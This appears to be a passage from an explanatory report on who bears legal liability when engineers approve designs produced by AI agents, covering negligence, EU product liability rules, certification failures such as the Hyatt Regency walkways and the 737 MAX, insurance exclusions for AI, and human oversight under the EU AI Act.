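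Lawyers have already been penalized over material that AI invented. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites to Intrinsic* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US patent office published a reprimand of a patent attorney over AI-invented citations to the patent's own record. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended another attorney for six months, matching a suspension by a federal appeals court. That attorney had filed a brief containing AI-invented material and made false statements to the court about using AI.

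Opponents and judges find errors like these quickly because they can look up the citations. A wrongly supported beam may stand for years before anyone notices that it sags too much, so the lack of engineering cases is weak evidence that engineers are using agents well.

More rules are likely. In May 2026, a New Jersey legislative committee advanced a bill to create a model policy on generative AI for licensed professionals (Woolston, 2026, *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*).

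### Designs that need no seal

Much American product engineering never involves a seal. Many states have an *industrial exemption*, which typically lets a manufacturer's employees do engineering work on the goods it produces without a license. Companies can therefore often design cars, turbine blades and medical devices without a licensed engineer in responsible charge. The rules of product regulators, such as the FAA and FDA, still apply.

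The exact limits vary by state. California's Professional Engineers Act does not reserve the design of electronic circuits for licensed electrical engineers, so an agent's chip design would not normally need a seal in California. The act also lets anyone prepare plans for a conventional wood-framed house of up to two storeys. If part of the house departs substantially from the usual framing rules, the building official must require a licensed engineer or architect for that part.

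NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* calls for states to end these exemptions and argues that every engineer in responsible charge of work that could affect public health, safety or welfare should have a licence. Agents strengthen the case a little, because they let a company produce more designs without hiring more engineers. But having a licence in structural or mechanical engineering does not ensure that an engineer can spot an agent's mistakes.

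For exempt work, a company's own procedures usually determine who approves a design and how much that person must know about it. The company can choose to hold its approvers to the same standard, and NSPE wrote its guide to seals partly for companies that want to do so. For the stent, the company would need an approver who could explain why the design needs 16% more crimping force and why that is acceptable.

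## Who is liable if an approved design fails?

Several people and companies can be liable for the same failure, but the AI agent can't be, because it isn't a legal person. An engineer who approved the design is normally liable only for carelessness, while the manufacturer can owe compensation even if everyone was careful. Contracts and insurance affect who finally pays.

### One failed vessel

Suppose the gas vessel goes into service with the agent's mistake, a design pressure of 10 bar instead of the 12 the owner ordered. It passes its test and at first holds 12 bar. But each filling stresses the welds 20% more than the designer intended. The fatigue life of a welded joint falls roughly with the cube of the stress, so the welds last about 58% as long as planned. A weld cracks, the gas ignites, and the explosion injures two workers and wrecks part of the plant.

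| Who | Legal basis of a claim | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who approved the design | Negligence | A competent engineer could have missed the error too |
| Engineer's employer | Responsibility for its employees' negligence, or breach of contract | No employee was negligent, or the contract limits the amount |
| Manufacturer | Product liability, without proof of carelessness | The vessel was not defective, or the defect did not cause the injury |
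| Software supplier | Contract, negligence or product liability | The licence disclaims the output, and the user should have checked it |
| Certifying body | Negligent inspection, where national law allows a claim | Its duty was limited, or the law gives it immunity |
| Insurer | The insurance policy | An exclusion applies |

### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the engineer owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the harm. In the United States, the required standard is normally the same peer-based standard of care that a seal certifies, though Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025) notes that a statute, code or contract can set a higher one. NSPE warns engineers against promising perfect work in a contract, because professional liability insurance doesn't cover such promises.

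Using an agent is therefore not careless in itself. The engineer could be found careless over the vessel because a competent engineer would have read the owner's order. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the group's examples of careless use include professionals failing to check output for errors and failing to explain to clients how they are using AI. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted two of the group's earlier statements.

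If most careful engineers would miss an error, the comparison with peers protects the engineer. The experiments on reviewers suggest that many conceptual errors are of this kind. In such cases, the injured workers might do better to argue that the employer was careless because it gave its reviewers too little time.

Replacing a junior engineer with an agent could also remove one route to compensation. If a junior engineer carelessly misreads the order, the employer is liable for the engineer's negligence. But Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that nobody can be liable in this way for an AI system's own failures, although an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses one wrongly. If the agent misreads the order and everyone involved behaved reasonably, there may be nobody to sue for negligence. Some duties close this gap. For example, an English hospital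 trust owes its patients a duty that it can't escape by blaming the developer of a faulty AI tool.

With the vessel, at least three parties missed the same mistake, and each might blame the others. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* notes that the taskforce's final statement discusses claims based on a "material contribution" to the damage, which can help claimants when a harm has several causes. The statement also accepts contributory negligence as a partial defence, so a court could reduce the compensation if, for instance, the injured person ignored a gas alarm.

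### Could it be negligent not to use an agent?

The taskforce thinks a professional could in principle be liable for not using AI. Its test is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism should have used it. Clark Hill goes further and suggests that avoiding AI may soon look like refusing to use computer-aided design.

That seems premature for letting an agent design a vessel, because qualified engineers can still reasonably disagree about whether it is safe. The argument is stronger for using an agent as an extra check. In the factory study, an agent built a second model for about US$2, and comparing it with the published model led researchers to a mistake in the published one. Once most firms run such a check, an engineer who skips it will find it harder to claim to have taken ordinary care.

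Manufacturers could face this argument sooner. In US product liability cases, "state of the art" means what was technically feasible at the time, regardless of what other companies did. Clark Hill quotes an Iowa Supreme Court ruling that "the inaction of an entire industry" is no excuse for leaving out a feasible safety advance. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to AI in engineering design.

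### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The original design hung the second-floor and fourth-floor walkways from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator changed this to two sets of shorter rods, so the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one.

In the original design, the nut under the upper beam held up only the upper walkway, because the rod carried the lower walkway's load directly to the roof. After the change, the nut held up both walkways, which doubled its load. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards found that even the original connection had only about 60% of the strength that the building code required, and doubling the load reduced that to about 30%.

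The structural engineers' firm had put its review stamp on the fabricator's drawings, which showed the new rods. In the disciplinary case, the engineers argued that fabricators usually design such connections. Missouri's licensing authorities and a state appeals court rejected this argument, and two engineers lost their Missouri licences. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

The engineers were held responsible for a change that they had approved without calculating its effect. An engineer could make the same mistake with an agent, which might redesign a connection to fix a meshing problem and return a drawing that looks almost identical to the approved one. A harness that lists every change since the last approval would make the redesign harder to miss, and an engineer who sketched the forces on the new connection would see the doubled load within minutes.

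### Liability without fault

Under *strict product liability*, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A vessel that can't safely hold the pressure its owner specified is defective, whether an agent or a person chose the wall thickness. The manufacturer therefore gains little by showing that it supervised the agent well. US states have similar rules for products, but they usually don't cover professional services such as an engineer's advice.

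The European Union has revised its product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853. The main changes bring software and AI into scope and allow claims for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount (Covington, 2025). The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved this date from 9 December.

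The two injured workers could claim from the vessel's manufacturer under the directive. The plant's owner could not claim for the building, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The owner would have to rely on its contract with the manufacturer.

One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It wouldn't help here, since anyone could have found the mistake by reading the order. It might help if a new alloy cracked in a way no laboratory had seen, but Finland does not allow the defence at all.

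The directive also lets judges order a company to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. They can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to comply, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer that used an agent can therefore expect requests for the harness's logs. If the evidence package listed "10 bar taken as the maximum pressure" and the engineer still signed, those logs would support a negligence claim against that engineer.

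### Is the agent itself a defective product?

The directive treats software as a product, so the injured workers might also sue the agent's supplier. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, though this no-fault liability does not cover lost money. An engineering software company could therefore be liable for an agent that runs on another developer's language model.

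It is unclear whether this extends to injuries from something the agent designed. The agent is not a component of the vessel, as a built-in pressure controller would be. The directive's introduction also excludes pure information from the definition of a product, and a stress report looks like information. But the directive counts digital manufacturing files as products because they control machines automatically. A file for 3D printing a bracket is therefore a product, while a drawing of the bracket for a human machinist may not be.

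The supplier would probably argue that the engineer should have checked the output. Under the directive, another party's mistake doesn't reduce the liability of a company whose defective product helped cause the harm. The argument matters more when a court decides whether the agent was defective, because users who are instructed to check the output can't reasonably expect every answer to be right. The argument would be weaker for an agent advertised as able to work overnight without supervision. No court appears to have decided such a case.

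The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

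### Which countries are ready

Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had draft laws, seven that had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five that had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed a new product liability law, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It did so in the week of 8 October, the date scheduled for the vote, as Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not yet put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

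In a country that misses the deadline, an injured worker can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the worker may have a claim against the state. The delay matters much more for a claim against the agent's supplier. It should matter little for a claim over the vessel itself, because the EU's 1985 directive already made manufacturers strictly liable for defective physical products.

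### What suppliers disclaim

In SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), an engineer and a lawyer expected suppliers to disclaim all liability for their software's output and leave the user to verify it.

Such a term binds the engineering company that accepted it, but not a plant worker who never agreed to it. The directive also prevents companies from using a contract to limit their product liability to an injured person, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. Disclaimers therefore mostly affect who pays in the end. The vessel's manufacturer might compensate the workers in full and then be unable to recover anything from the agent's supplier.

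The developer of the underlying language model is less directly involved in the accident. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not have foreseen. Suppliers that market an agent specifically for sizing pressure vessels will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen a vessel bursting.

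Reed Smith advises companies to check how their contracts divide responsibility and whether those contracts give them access to the information needed to defend a claim. If an AI agent did the work, a company would want to know which version of the language model ran on a given day, and would want the supplier to keep that information for as long as the product could injure someone.

### When the certifier relied on the manufacturer

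The workers could also try to sue the notified body that checked the vessel's design, though whether they can depends largely on national law. In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to inspect devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must act if they have evidence that a device may not comply. A court would have to decide whether a careful inspector should have compared the vessel's design pressure with the owner's order or could accept the manufacturer's figure.

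Public authorities have stronger protection from liability in the United States. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue the government over the FAA's decision to check only a sample of manufacturers' work. The FAA relies heavily on sampling and lets employees of approved manufacturers make many certification findings on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how delegated certification can fail. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. A system called MCAS could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, which crashed in October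 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of people who died in the second crash. Delegating approvals to Boeing employees let the FAA use engineers who knew the aircraft well, but it also meant that the FAA learned less about a dangerous change. If an AI agent designs a part and writes its safety assessment, and the manufacturer's employees approve both on the regulator's behalf, there may be even less independent knowledge of the design.

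### Insurance exclusions for AI

Insurers began to add broad AI exclusions to their policies in 2025 and 2026. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published several for generative AI. *Exclusion* (2025), one of these, removes cover from product liability policies for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An engineering agent clearly fits this definition, but an ordinary finite-element program doesn't.

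A second form applies to general liability policies. Both forms are optional for insurers. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported strong interest from insurers before the forms launched. The law firm Cohen Seglias, in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, warns that a construction company could lose cover for an injury traced to a flawed AI-generated structural calculation.

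Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August 2026. No insurer operating under ordinary state approval offered replacement cover. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

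Engineers depend on errors-and-omissions insurance because general liability insurance often excludes professional services. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley wrote for some errors-and-omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, and also to a failure "to identify or detect" content that somebody else made with AI. An engineer whose policy had this wording could lose cover for missing a mistake in a subcontractor's AI-written calculation, even if the engineer hadn't used AI.

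Insurers that specialise in engineers have been more cautious about changing their policies. NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports that most did not yet consider AI when deciding whom to insure, but had begun to ask firms how they supervise and review AI-assisted work. A later survey of 15 such insurers, reported in Araullo's *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (2026), found that 80% saw design firms' adoption of AI as a potential disruptor. The same share ranked structural engineering as the field with the most severe claims.

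Liability may be easier to insure when a person has signed off the work. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, summarising a report on professional liability, say that an insurer may be willing to cover a person's failure to detect a language model's error. They treat a fault that affects many policyholders at once as a separate concern. If a thousand firms use the same model and it misreads the same kind of drawing, their insurers could face a thousand related claims in one year.

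A company should read its insurance policies before an agent does any design work. If a manufacturer had the ISO exclusion on its product policy, it might have to pay the injured workers from its own funds.

### Does the signer just take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

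An engineer who signs off hundreds of agent-made decisions a week could be held liable for a failed design because they signed it, even though the agent chose the design, a manager set the deadline and the supplier disclaimed responsibility for the output.

But a signature also gives someone the power to refuse. Without a named signer, an unsafe design can go ahead because nobody has the job of stopping it. The Hyatt engineers had this power and the knowledge to use it, so it was reasonable to hold them responsible, and Elish's account fits them poorly.

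In the 737 MAX case, prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA about the flight-control software MCAS. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him that MCAS's role had expanded, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Employees find it hard to refuse approval when the person asking controls their careers. In 2020, Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with the work of employees who certify aircraft for the FAA.

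Naming a signer is fair only if that person has enough time and information to judge the design, and can reject it without being punished. An employer that withholds any of these should bear most of the blame if the design fails. A company could protect its signers by having someone outside the project handle disputes over rejected designs, and by recording how much time each signer had for the review. Those records would also help a court decide whether a signer was careless or overloaded.

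### Whether the EU's human oversight rule applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Giving a signer these abilities would answer much of Elish's criticism, but the article normally doesn't cover engineering design tools.

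The act treats an AI system as high-risk in two main situations. The first is when the system has a listed use, such as recruitment or the safety of a gas supply network. Engineering design is not on the list. The second is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside check. A neural network that controls when the gas vessel's supply valve closes could qualify. An agent that sized the vessel's wall or wrote ordinary code for the valve does not, because the agent never becomes part of the vessel.

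The rules for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A company that wants its engineers to have the Article 14 powers when they review an agent's design will have to write those powers into its own procedures.
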